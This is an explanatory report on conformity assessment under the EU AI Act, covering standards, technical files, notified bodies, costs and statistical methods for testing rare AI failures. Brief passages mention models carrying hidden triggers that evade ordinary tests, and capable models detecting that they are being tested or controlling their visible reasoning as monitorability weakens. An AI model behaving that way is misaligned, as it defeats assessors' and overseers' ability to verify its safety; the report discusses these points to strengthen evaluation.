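The Act's other requirements do not fill this gap. Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, split Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements and had four raters classify them. Only 27, or 31%, directly address sources of risk specific to AI, such as unrepresentative data or people trusting a machine too much. Another 40 require a process and 20 require a document. All 18 requirements in Article 9 are in the process group, so providers must look for risks, but the article does not list the AI-specific ones.

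Schnitzer and colleagues listed 40 risk sources that the articles imply. They stress that the list is a minimum and does not explicitly cover *distribution shift*, which occurs when the inputs a system receives in use begin to differ from its training data. A new phone camera could be enough to cause such a shift for the mole tool. The 31% figure is approximate because the raters all came from AI engineering and research at the same institution and agreed least about which requirements were specific to AI.

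Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, turn the same obligations into checks that an assessor can carry out. They group the obligations under eleven headings and use two kinds of check. *Controls* cover procedures, documents and safeguards, such as whether an operator can override the system at any time. *Tests* examine the system's behaviour, for example by feeding it extreme inputs. Each check applies to the data, the model, the provider's processes or the final product. The researchers are trying the scheme on software from the truck maker Scania that detects cyberattacks on vehicles.

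An assessor who works through these tables is unlikely to forget a whole topic. But only 13 of the 66 checks are tests, and the only test listed under accuracy and uncertainty is calibration, which checks whether a system that reports 80% confidence is right about 80% of the time. Elsewhere the tables call for evidence of performance without giving a pass mark, so an assessor would still not know whether 90% recall is enough. Omitting pass marks is reasonable for a general scheme, which Buscemi and colleagues do not present as exhaustive.

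### What standards add and where they stand

Harmonised standards are the usual place to look for detailed criteria. The European Commission has requested them in ten areas. Providers need not follow them, but a system that meets a standard cited in the Official Journal is presumed to conform, and the authorities must prove otherwise.

EN 18286:2026, on quality management, is the first standard to get that far. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks technology regulation, a Commission decision in the Official Journal made it applicable on 14 October. The standard changes rather little about the behaviour of a given system, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says it "changes everything".

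EN 18286 sets requirements for the provider's organisation. The October 2025 draft, in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), has clauses on responsibilities, staff competence, data management, verification, changes and serious incidents. It defines quality as compliance with regulation and leaves out the customer expectations that ordinary quality standards include. The maker of the mole tool would need a procedure for setting and checking its recall threshold, but it could follow the standard whether it chose 90% or 70%. Providers should therefore not treat EN 18286 as evidence that their data are representative or their system accurate. They also should not assume that a certificate under the older international standard ISO/IEC 42001 is a substitute, because the Commission says that standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality system that the AI Act requires.

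The draft on risk management comes closer to setting thresholds. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but specifies no acceptable levels. It defines acceptable risk by reference to "the current values of society" and leaves providers to work out what those values are.

CEN's draft on logging, *AI trustworthiness framework*, is more concrete. It ties the records a provider must keep to the harm they might help explain. If a harm is irreversible, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. A missed melanoma may take months or years to come to light, so the mole tool's logs would need to be kept that long.

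The other standards are further behind:

| Subject | Standard or draft | Latest stage found |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Applicable since 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Enquiry (formal consultation) began May 2026; German comment period closed 11 November |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry began 28 May 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | Under development, July 2026 |
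| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Under development, July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Under development, July 2026 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Under development, July 2026 |
| Datasets | prEN 18284 | Under development, July 2026 |
| Conformity assessment framework | prEN 18285 | Under development, July 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | No general draft in the July list | Computer vision draft (prEN 18281) under development |

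The July entries come from Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's quality portal that does not give each draft's stage. In January 2026 the drafting committee's work programme listed accuracy and robustness as prEN 18229-2, but that number now belongs to transparency. The data sheet lists only the main drafts, so the committee has probably moved accuracy and robustness to one it leaves out. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the eventual standard to explain how to select and validate metrics and to leave the hard choices to providers.

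According to their catalogue entries, the risk management standard is forecast for publication at the end of March 2027 and the logging standard at the end of May. The Commission must then review each one before it can be cited, which took about three months from adoption for EN 18286. On that schedule, both would be ready before the duties for listed uses begin in December 2027, but providers would have only a few months to apply them.

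### Should standards bodies settle questions of rights?

Critics doubt that technical committees should write these rules. Traditional product standards deal with matters in which engineers are the experts, such as how much shock a helmet absorbs, but the risk management draft has to deal with dignity, privacy and discrimination. It distinguishes absolute rights, which nobody may limit, from qualified rights, which allow justified interference. Under the draft, affected people's perceptions may inform whether an interference has occurred but do not decide it. A committee can restate what courts have held on such points, but it lacks the training and the authority to go further.

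The other complaint is about access. Experts join the committee through their national standards body, and companies can pay for the time this work takes more easily than charities can. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half the committee's members came from companies or consultancies. Even reading a draft can cost money. The German edition, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), starts at €173.40. Charging for drafts is in tension with a 2024 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public has an overriding interest in seeing them. The public can comment through national bodies, but only for limited periods. The Finnish body, SFS (2026), took comments on the risk management draft from 10 May to 9 July.

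Delays intensified the dispute. In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC decided that late AI standards could be published after a successful enquiry vote, without the usual second, formal vote. They also let a small group of experts finish the most delayed drafts. Skipping the formal vote saves months but removes the national bodies' last chance to reject a text changed in response to comments. CEN and CENELEC described the measures as exceptional and said they would preserve consultation and consensus. EN 18286 still went through a formal vote.

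In its defence, the European Commission says that the committee includes people from industry, society and academia, and that the Commission checks the result. Its officials attend meetings but do not draft, and it reviews the substance of each standard before citing it. The review does protect against standards that misstate the law. But it comes late, when providers are waiting and a refusal would be disruptive, and it cannot make up for people who were absent when the committee chose between lawful options.

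The objection is strongest against a committee that sets limits on how much harm to rights is tolerable. The risk management draft sets no such limits, so the provider has to set them. If it is troubling for a committee to decide that a tool may miss one melanoma in ten, it should be more troubling for the company selling the tool to decide it alone. EN 18286's draft includes an annex on consulting affected people about fundamental rights, but the annex is informative, so a provider can follow the standard while ignoring the annex.

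A better division of labour would have the committees decide how to measure performance, including how to calculate recall and report it by group, and have public authorities set minimum levels for narrow uses where errors do grave harm. The Act already provides a way to do this, since the Commission may adopt its own common specifications in certain circumstances, including when the harmonised standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights.

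## The assessment step by step: documents, quality system and examination

Once a provider has fixed its criteria, it must prove that its system meets them, mostly with documents. The *technical documentation*, often called the technical file, describes one system and the tests on it, while the quality management system covers everything the provider makes. Under internal control, the provider checks both itself. A notified body reads the same documents but can also ask for data, run its own tests and, as a last resort, examine the model.

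### Internal control

In Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, Annex VI sets out the rules for internal control in four short points. Suppose a company wants to sell a tool that ranks job applicants.

The company starts with its quality management system, which must cover the thirteen subjects in Article 17. These include which tests staff carry out and how often, how they handle data, how they report serious incidents, and who is responsible for what. Annex VI refers to an "established" system, so a handbook that nobody follows is not enough. A sensible check is to pick one recent release and ask for the records that each procedure should have produced. Banks can rely on their existing governance rules for most of this, but not for risk management, monitoring or incident reporting.

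Next, the company examines the technical file against the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, which cover matters such as data, human oversight and accuracy. Annex VI requires the provider to examine the information in the file but not to test the tool again, so the assessment can be no better than the tests already in the file.

Finally, the company checks that its development process and its plan for monitoring the tool after release match the file. A file can look complete but describe the tool incorrectly. For example, it might describe a screen that shows recruiters the reasons for each score, even though the developers have dropped that screen.

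### What the technical file contains

Annex IV lists nine parts. The right-hand column below gives questions that a careful examiner might ask about the hiring tool.

| Part of the file | What it must contain | What an examiner looks for |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General description | Intended purpose, version, hardware, connected software, user interface, instructions | Do the sales brochures promise uses that the stated purpose leaves out? |
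| 2. Design and development | Design choices and trade-offs, bought-in components, origin and labelling of data, oversight measures, planned changes, security, test reports | Can the examiner trace each claim to a test and each test to a dataset? Do the labels for "good" applicants merely copy past recruiters' choices? |
| 3. Functioning and control | Limits, accuracy overall and for particular groups, foreseeable unintended outcomes | Do the same limits appear in the instructions that employers receive? |
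| 4. Metrics | Why the performance metrics suit this system | Does any metric count suitable applicants whom the tool ranks too low? |
| 5. Risk management | The process under Article 9 | Did any risk on the list lead to a change in the design? |
| 6. Changes | Relevant changes over the system's life | Did staff repeat the tests after each change? |
| 7. Standards | Harmonised standards applied, or a detailed account of what the provider did instead | Which requirements does no standard cover? |
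| 8. Declaration | A copy of the EU declaration of conformity | Does it identify the same system as the rest of the file? |
| 9. Monitoring | How the provider will evaluate performance after release | Who reviews which figures, and what result makes them act? |

Most of the work is in the second part, where someone responsible must date and sign every test report. The eighth part is a copy of the declaration, which the provider can sign only after examining the file, so in practice the provider adds it last.

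If the AI is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, one file covers both the AI Act and the product law. The provider must keep the file for ten years after release.

### Declaration, CE mark and registration

A provider that is satisfied with its checks signs the *EU declaration of conformity*. The declaration identifies the system, lists the standards the provider used and gives the name and function of the person signing. Drawing it up makes the provider legally responsible for meeting the requirements. If the system processes personal data, the declaration must also state that it complies with EU data protection law. That statement goes beyond the assessment, which covers only the AI Act's requirements.

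The provider then adds the CE mark. For software, this can be a digital mark that users access through the interface. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the mark, so a buyer who sees no number can tell that only the provider assessed the system.

Before releasing a system with a listed use, the provider must also register it in an EU database. The entry describes the system's purpose, inputs and basic logic, and includes the declaration and the instructions for use. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it, so a rejected job applicant could look up how well a hiring tool is supposed to work. The applicant couldn't see the tests behind that figure, because the technical file stays private. Providers register systems for policing, migration and border control in a restricted section, without the instructions,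 and systems for critical infrastructure in national registers.

The Act allows exceptions in emergencies. A market surveillance authority may admit a system to its national market before the assessment is complete, for example to protect lives. It must first conclude that the system meets the requirements. This condition is odd, because the procedure meant to establish this is unfinished. In urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities may start using a system and request permission afterwards. If the market surveillance authority refuses, they must stop using the system at once and discard the results.

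### When a notified body examines the system

A company selling emotion-recognition software, for example, may need assessment by a notified body under Annex VII. The company submits one application for its quality management system and another for the technical file, and declares in each that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body.

The notified body checks the quality system against Article 17 and gives the company a reasoned decision. It also examines the technical file, and its powers go well beyond reading:

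- **Data.** Where relevant, the company must give it full access to the training, validation and test data, if necessary through a remote connection.
- **Tests.** It may require more evidence or further tests. If the company's own tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
- **The model.** It may examine the trained model, including its parameters, but only if this is necessary and all other reasonable means have failed. It must give reasons for the request, and the company keeps its legal protection for trade secrets.

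This order makes sense for most questions. An examiner who wants to know how often the software mistakes fear for anger will learn more from testing it on new photographs than from reading a list of its parameters. The order is less suitable for finding a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, because ordinary tests are unlikely to set the trigger off. An examiner who suspects one would first have to spend time on methods that will probably fail. Notified bodies have the same powers over AI in regulated products.

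If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate, which may carry conditions. The certificate lasts up to four years for listed uses and five for regulated products, and renewing it requires another assessment. If the system fails, the notified body must give detailed reasons for refusing a certificate. A system that fails because of its training data must be retrained before the company can apply again. The company can appeal, but the Act does not specify who hears the appeal.

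After approval, the notified body audits the company periodically. It may visit the premises where staff develop the software and may retest certified systems. If a system no longer meets the requirements, the notified body must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate unless the company corrects the fault by a deadline. If the notified body closes, its certificates can stay valid for nine months, provided another notified body takes responsibility for the systems.

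### Costs and help for smaller firms

The main official cost estimates come from the 2021 memorandum accompanying the Commission's proposal. The Commission expected compliance to cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000 in 2025, and verification to add €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these costs are roughly 5% to 9% of the system's value. The Commission also estimated that users would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

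These figures are based on an average system and do not cover firms that lack a quality management system. The study behind the Commission's estimates put the cost of setting one up at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,400 a year to maintain it. A large firm can spread this cost over many systems, but for a start-up with a single product it could exceed the product's value. All these figures predate the final Act and its standards, so they are a poor basis for a budget today.

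The European Parliament and Council of the European Union responded to this burden in 2026 by allowing small and medium-sized firms (fewer than 250 staff) and small mid-caps (fewer than 750) to use a simplified form for the technical file. The Commission must create the form, and notified bodies must accept it. The form still has to cover all nine parts of Annex IV, so a provider using it can write less about its tests but cannot skip them.

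The other concession lets small and medium-sized firms meet some quality system requirements in a simplified way, under guidelines from the Commission. It excludes small mid-caps and small firms with partner or linked companies. This concession could save firms more money than the form because the quality system is the larger expense. The savings will depend on which requirements the guidelines relax.

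Medical device makers may also struggle to get an assessment in time. Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, expects that designation under the AI Act might begin in early 2027 if legislators act quickly. Notified bodies would then have less than two years to obtain designation and assess devices before the product duties start. Manufacturers can avoid adding to the delay by preparing their files now.

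### capAI, an early template

*capAI* (Floridi, Holweg, Taddeo and colleagues, 2022) gave providers a template for this work before the Act was final. Its procedure, developed at Oxford and based on the Commission's proposal, covers a system's design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement, and produces three documents.

The main document is an internal review protocol, which an organisation uses to check, at each stage, how well it can prevent, respond to and correct failures. The protocol stays confidential, but the organisation can produce it as evidence in a legal dispute. A short datasheet contains the information required for the public database. An optional scorecard describes the system's purpose, values, data and governance for customers and others.

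The protocol's main strength is that it requires developers to record trade-offs when they make them. A developer who must explain at the design stage why a hiring tool favours speed over a second human check cannot easily invent a better reason later. The procedure also covers the system's retirement, which Annex IV does not treat separately.

*capAI* is intended to go beyond the law and examine ethical questions that the Act leaves open. It describes the result as an "independent" assessment, but an organisation that follows the protocol is still reviewing itself. It also argues that a standardised, auditable process can avoid the most common failures. That is plausible for failures caused by a missed step, but a team can follow every step and still choose a poor test. A provider using the procedure today would have to check each part against the final Act, including the 2026 amendments.

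### A trial run on a system that reads emotions

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) tried a full cycle of assessment, repair and reassessment on RIOT, an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's facial expression. The original software was no longer maintained, so they rebuilt it and assessed the new version. They used a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer that works like a long questionnaire. They assessed two of its six topics, reliability and fairness.

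The fairness questions revealed that the training images came with no information about age, sex or race, so nobody could check whether the software worked equally well for different people. The researchers used another program to estimate these characteristics and found that most of the faces were white.

They found the reliability problem only when they tested the model. It sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise and was right about 54% of the time, roughly twice as often as chance. But its average confidence was about 27%, close to the 25% it would have if it gave all four emotions equal probability. The existing documents reported accuracy but not confidence, so someone who only read them would have missed the problem.

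Autischer and colleagues concluded that the model was not dependable, but the evidence supports a narrower claim. The model was right 54% of the time while reporting 27% confidence, so it was more accurate than its scores suggested. The training method ignored the overall scale of the model's outputs, which probably made the scores meaningless as probabilities. This is still a fault, because an operator could not use the scores to decide which answers to trust.

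The researchers then built a larger model, added images and trained it differently. Accuracy rose to 68%, above their minimum of 60%, and confidence rose to 79%. The accuracy figures come from different sets of images, so the gain may not be exactly 14 points. The new model seems overconfident, because its confidence is about ten points higher than its accuracy. The researchers treated the higher confidence as an improvement, but they should have compared it with accuracy before giving the model a pass on reliability.

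The fairness assessment was also lenient. Accuracy was nearly 70% for white faces and 62% for Black faces, a gap the researchers considered acceptable, but it was 46% for people aged 70 and over. The researchers still passed the system because they could not find more images of older people and did not consider older people the installation's main audience. They acknowledged that the problem would have to be fixed before the system was put to other uses. But older people also visit art installations, and the provider of a real product would have to either exclude them from the intended purpose or explain why such poor accuracy was appropriate for them.

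This exercise improved the software, but it was not a conformity assessment under the Act. The catalogue is not a harmonised standard, and the researchers left out four of its six topics. They also note that a provider would need a quality management system, a complete technical file and a monitoring system. Without harmonised standards or common specifications to follow, the provider would also need a notified body.

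### How assessments go wrong

No provider has yet had to complete an assessment under the Act's high-risk rules, so there is no record of failures under the Act to study. The RIOT trial and older product scandals show where failures might occur.

Providers are often tempted to write the documents after the fact. The Act requires the technical file to exist before release, but a provider can still finish the system first and then write a tidy account of its development. An examiner can compare the dates on risk assessments and test reports with the developers' version history. It is a bad sign if a pass mark first appears after the test results, or if the design history shows no rejected options. Autischer and colleagues found that working through the catalogue during development produced much of the documentation. Their sources for the original installation included news articles and a TED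 talk, which were not produced for an assessment.

A provider may also **test the wrong version**. The researchers treated their rebuilt model as equivalent to the original, but acknowledged that the two might behave differently in unusual cases. This was reasonable for a study of the assessment process, but a provider could not sell the original based on tests of the copy. An examiner can catch the mistake by comparing digital fingerprints of the tested model files and the files on sale. For an online service, the examiner should check the model customers actually reach, which may differ from the one in the file.

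Buyers and authorities can also **mistake a certified process for a safe product**. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone while TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, was certifying its quality system. The company hid the silicone before announced inspections. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that the medical device rules then in force did not generally require notified bodies to make unannounced inspections or test devices, though notified bodies had to act on evidence of a problem. Annex VII has a similar weakness after approval. It requires periodic audits but not unannounced ones, and lets the notified body decide whether to test certified systems again. Notified bodies should test the version on sale at each audit.

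The same case raised doubts about **assessors paid by the companies they assess**, because a notified body that refuses too many clients may lose business to a more lenient one. The AI Act tries to limit this by barring notified bodies from consultancy that could compromise their independence, and by requiring them to report refusals to their national authority and to each other. A provider therefore cannot hide a refusal from the next body it approaches. The Commission can investigate a notified body and withdraw its designation if the member state fails to act.

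The public does not receive reports of refusals, so a hospital or an employer cannot tell whether a notified body ever refuses to certify a system. National authorities could publish the refusal rate for each body. A low rate might only mean that the body's clients prepare well, so the authorities should also publish how often the systems it certified later needed correction or withdrawal.

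## Measuring how often an unpredictable system fails

A test report with no failures in it may come from a very safe system or from a very short test. Suppose a company sells software that listens to emergency calls and suggests how urgent each one is, a listed use under essential services. The failure that matters most is rating a life-threatening call as non-urgent. The company has decided, by the kind of reasoning used for the mole tool, that this may happen in at most 1 in 1,000 life-threatening calls. It now needs to know how many such calls to test. (The figures for this example are invented.)

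### What a clean test proves

Let *p* be the true failure rate. The software handles one call correctly with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent calls in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If that probability is under 5%, a clean run would be a surprising result for a system with that failure rate, so the tester can rule out *p*, and anything worse, with 95% confidence. The highest rate the tester cannot rule out is the solution of

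> (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. Drug safety specialists use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

Srivastava (2026) gives the exact counts in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system. It takes 29 trials without a failure to show a failure rate below 1 in 10, 299 to show one below 1 in 100, and 2,995 to show one below 1 in 1,000. The company therefore needs to test its system on about 3,000 life-threatening calls.

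Showing that a system fails a tenth as often takes ten times as many trials. The computerised protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station had a target of one failure in 10,000 demands. Showing with 99% confidence that it meets this target takes between 10,000 and 100,000 test demands, according to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022). For a target of one failure in a billion, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) estimates that about three billion runs without a failure are needed.

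A test with no failures gives an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. Software that fails on average once in 5,000 calls has a better than even chance of completing 3,000 calls without a failure, and its test report would then be the same as that of software that never fails.

### Allowing for one or two failures

If the test turns up one failure, the ceiling is the failure rate *p* at which the chance of one failure *or none* is 5%. The equation becomes (1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05, and the ceiling rises to about 4.7/*n*. With two failures, it is about 6.3/*n*.

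| Failures allowed | Ceiling on the rate | Trials needed to show less than 1 in 1,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | about 3,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | about 4,750 | 31% |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | about 6,300 | 39% |
| 12 | 19.4/*n* | about 19,400 | 82% |

Providers tend to overlook the last column. Software whose true failure rate is half the limit will still fail the 3,000-call test about four times in five. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, also plans for a true rate of about half the limit. A provider that wants a good chance of passing needs either a much longer test or much better software.

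The company also has to pick its row before it starts. If it begins with the first row and moves down one row whenever a failure spoils the result, stopping at the third, it will pass software that is exactly at the limit about 9% of the time instead of 5%. *CORE-RL* (2026), which covers systems that learn by trial and error, suggests adding trials only while a pass still looks possible. That saves money, but the tester then needs a stricter pass mark each time they check the results. If the company fixes the fault behind a failure, it has a new version, and the old version's clean calls no longer prove anything about the software.

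### What breaks the calculation

The formula assumes independent trials, and recordings are often not independent. If ten bystanders ring about the same crash, the software may get all ten calls right or all ten wrong. Three thousand recordings of 300 crashes then count as only 300 trials, and the ceiling is 1 in 100. If the results within each crash have a correlation of 0.5, the usual correction gives about 545 trials. The simplest remedy is to use one call per incident. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* shows that Bayesian methods can do without the assumption, though assessors who use such a method have to defend the prior beliefs they put into it.

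Testers can make a similar mistake when outputs are random. If the software contains a language model, the same call can get different ratings on different runs. Running 100 calls 30 times each produces 3,000 results, but they cover only 100 calls. To estimate the overall failure rate, it is better to run 3,000 different calls once each, at the settings customers will get. Repeated runs are better for finding inputs that fail only sometimes. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran each harmful request 20 times on a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to check whether it refused. A single run agreed with the majority of the 20 for 92.5% of requests, and the paper recommends at least three runs. However, the majority result is a poor measure of safety, because a model that complies with a harmful request in 8 of 20 runs counts as refusing it.

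Developers often use another language model to decide which outputs are failures. In tests reported in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026), such a grader approved between 38% and 94% of wrong answers. A grader that approves 94% of them catches 6% of failures, so 3,000 trials with no reported failure would show only that the true failure rate is below about 1.7%. Experts should regrade a random sample of outputs, including some that the grader passed.

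A test set can also differ from real use. Suppose the software misses 1 in 2,000 life-threatening calls from quiet rooms and 1 in 200 from noisy streets. If 10% of the test calls are noisy, the average is just under 1 in 1,000 and the software meets its limit. If 40% of real calls are noisy, the rate in use is 2.3 in 1,000. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* proposes describing the conditions of use as probabilities and drawing test cases to match. The company can instead test each condition separately and weight the results by how common each condition is. Both methods require finding out how many real calls are noisy, but the second lets the company recalculate the rate as it learns more about its customers.

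Reusing a test set makes it less reliable, because each time developers study the failed calls and adjust the software, the set becomes a little more like training data. A change of conditions can do far more damage, as shown by results from *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents carry out long engineering tasks. The agents developed solutions using visible test cases and were then scored on hidden ones. On five of the nine tasks where both kinds of case came from the same source, the hidden score was at most 3.1 points lower. On two tasks where the solution had to work for new machines or new regions, the agents forecast hidden scores of 75 to 82 and got 24 to 33. A provider can limit the harm from reuse by having someone outside the development team keep a sealed test set and open it only once. For the same reason, a notified body that runs its own tests should write new cases.

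### Looking for rare and severe failures

An ambulance dispatch system's failure rate counts an ambulance that arrives ten minutes late the same as one that never arrives. Severe failures need a separate, lower limit. They may never occur in random testing, so testers search for them deliberately.

One method is perturbation, in which the tester takes a call that the software rated correctly and changes something that should make no difference, such as the background noise or the caller's choice of words. If the rating changes, the new rating is wrong, and no doctor is needed to confirm it. Out-of-range tests use inputs the provider never meant the software to handle, such as a call in an unsupported language or one where nobody speaks. The software should hand these calls over to a person. Buscemi and colleagues include such a handover among their robustness checks. They also list deliberate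 attacks and *fault injection*, in which testers deliberately break a component to see whether the rest of the system still works.

These tests find failures but do not produce a failure rate, because the tester picked the cases for being difficult. *Importance sampling* recovers the rate by weighting the results. If the tester makes a type of call 50 times as common in the test as in real life, each failure on it counts as a fiftieth of a failure. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applied this to school mathematics problems, generating about 100,000 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. Failures clustered heavily. For one model, 82% of the failures on a problem about juggling balls occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. The method first runs a modest number of versions, shifts its sampling towards the values that caused failures, and repeats.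 In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer runs than random sampling to estimate the failure rate equally precisely. It also distinguished two models that a normal test would rate as equals. Both were over 99.9% accurate, but one failed 0.025% of the time and the other 0.061%.

That is a large saving, but it depends on describing the inputs as a list of adjustable parts, which is much harder for a call from a frightened person than for a juggling problem. The method also needs some failures to learn from, and Kim and colleagues excluded problems that produced too few. They counted a failure only when most of a model's repeated answers were wrong, so their failure rates apply to a system that chooses its answer by majority vote.

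Simulation can produce as many rare situations as testers need. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes three measures for deciding when to stop testing: the estimated probability of failure, the share of possible disturbances that the tests covered, and the share of the system's reachable states that they covered. All three are calculated within the simulator, so three million simulated calls without a failure show a failure rate below one in a million only for simulated callers, who may describe their symptoms more clearly than real ones.

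Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a property holds for every input. It works only where someone can state the property exactly. An engineer can state that a call with no rating after five seconds goes to a human dispatcher, and can try to prove that the surrounding code always does this, but nobody can write down which words make a call life-threatening. Proof also reduces the testing that remains. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* calculates the overall failure rate by multiplying the share of use the proof leaves out by the failure rate within that share. If a proof covers 99.9% of use, an overall target of one failure in a billion runs requires only one in a million in the remainder, so three million runs without a failure are enough instead of three billion.

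### How far tests and real use diverge

The best recent evidence comes from a randomised study. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different language model, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the answers.

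The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the full scenario directly. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was less often than the control group. The models alone correctly identified what to do next in 56.3% of cases, while their users did so in less than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) proposes splitting such a gap into the separate assumptions behind a test, so that developers can check the most important ones before release. The study reports enough detail to try this. In conversation with real people, the models mentioned a relevant condition about 69% of the time, so roughly 26 points were lost before the model made a good suggestion, often because people left out symptoms. At least another 34 points were lost afterwards, because people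 did not include the suggestion in their answer. The split is approximate, since calculating the losses in a different order might change their sizes. Still, more than half the gap arose after the model's suggestion, at a step that no test of the model alone includes.

Cheaper tests did not reveal the problem. Models' scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while the people using it scored below 20%. When Bean and colleagues replaced the people with simulated patients, the simulated patients did better, and their results were only weakly related to those of the human participants. The models in the study (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old and the participants were not ill, so the percentages do not show how a current product would perform, but the lesson about method does not depend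 on them.

For tools that read medical scans, the gap is smaller. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis from November 2025, compared benchmark studies with clinical use for software that finds bleeding in the brain. In clinical use, the sensitivity of commercial systems (the share of bleeds they find) was lower by 0.077, a relative drop of 8.1%. These figures imply that sensitivity fell from about 95% to 87%, so the systems missed about 13 bleeds in 100 instead of 5. For bleeding between the skull and the brain's outer membrane, sensitivity fell by 0.134.

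Other tools performed almost as well on outside data. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review of six studies, includes a CE-marked program for prostate cancer that found 96% of significant cancers in its developers' data and 95% in outside data. Six studies are few, and testing on outside data is not the same as live use. Still, the differences range from one point to sixty, so assessors cannot correct for them by deducting a standard amount from every test score.

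Tests before release also miss failures that nobody thought to test for, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists among the main limits of current methods. A capable model may also detect that it is being tested or control what its visible reasoning shows. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

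### Testing on real people before release

When laboratory tests predict this unevenly, the natural next step is to test the system in real conditions, though this exposes people to a product that nobody has yet shown to be safe. The AI Act allows such testing in two ways.

Under Chapter VI of the EU AI Act, a *regulatory sandbox* is a controlled framework in which a provider develops and tests an innovative system for a limited time, under an authority's supervision and following an agreed plan, which can include tests in real conditions. Every member state must have at least one sandbox, alone or jointly with others. The European Union moved the deadline for this requirement back by a year, to 2 August 2027, and allowed the AI Office to open its own sandbox for the systems it supervises, with priority for smaller firms. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the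 EU AI Act*, doubted that member states would easily staff sandboxes, coordinate them and attract providers; the extra year helps most with staffing.

The EU AI Act's *Article 60* also allows providers to test a system outside a sandbox. The provider submits a plan to the market surveillance authority covering the test's objectives, methods, places, people, duration and monitoring. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law does not allow tacit approval. This is a weak point because an understaffed authority will approve the most plans without reading them. The test may last up to six months, and the provider can extend it by another six by notifying the authority and explaining why.

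Participants must give informed consent before the test. The EU AI Act's *Article 61 Informed consent to participate in testing in real world conditions* (2024) requires the provider to explain the test's nature, objectives, conditions and possible inconvenience. Participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and have their data deleted. Police tests can go ahead without consent where asking would make the test impossible, as long as the test does not harm the people involved. Qualified staff must oversee every test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The provider must report any serious incident and reduce the danger at once or, failing that, suspend or end the test. It must also have a procedure for recalling the system, and it is liable for any damage. Authorities can inspect without notice.

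Requiring consent makes it harder to test some of the systems that most need a realistic test. Someone reporting a heart attack cannot read an information sheet first, so the emergency-call company could hardly run a live test under Article 60. It could replay recordings to learn how the software handles real callers, but it would not learn how dispatchers react to the software's advice. Where people can consent, those who do may be younger, healthier or more comfortable with technology than those who decline.

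Sample size also limits what real-world tests can show. In the mole example, 10,000 patients included 100 with melanoma. Even if the system missed none of them in a six-month test of that size, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its miss rate at 3%. Real-world tests are better at showing how people use a system than at proving that its failure rate is very low.

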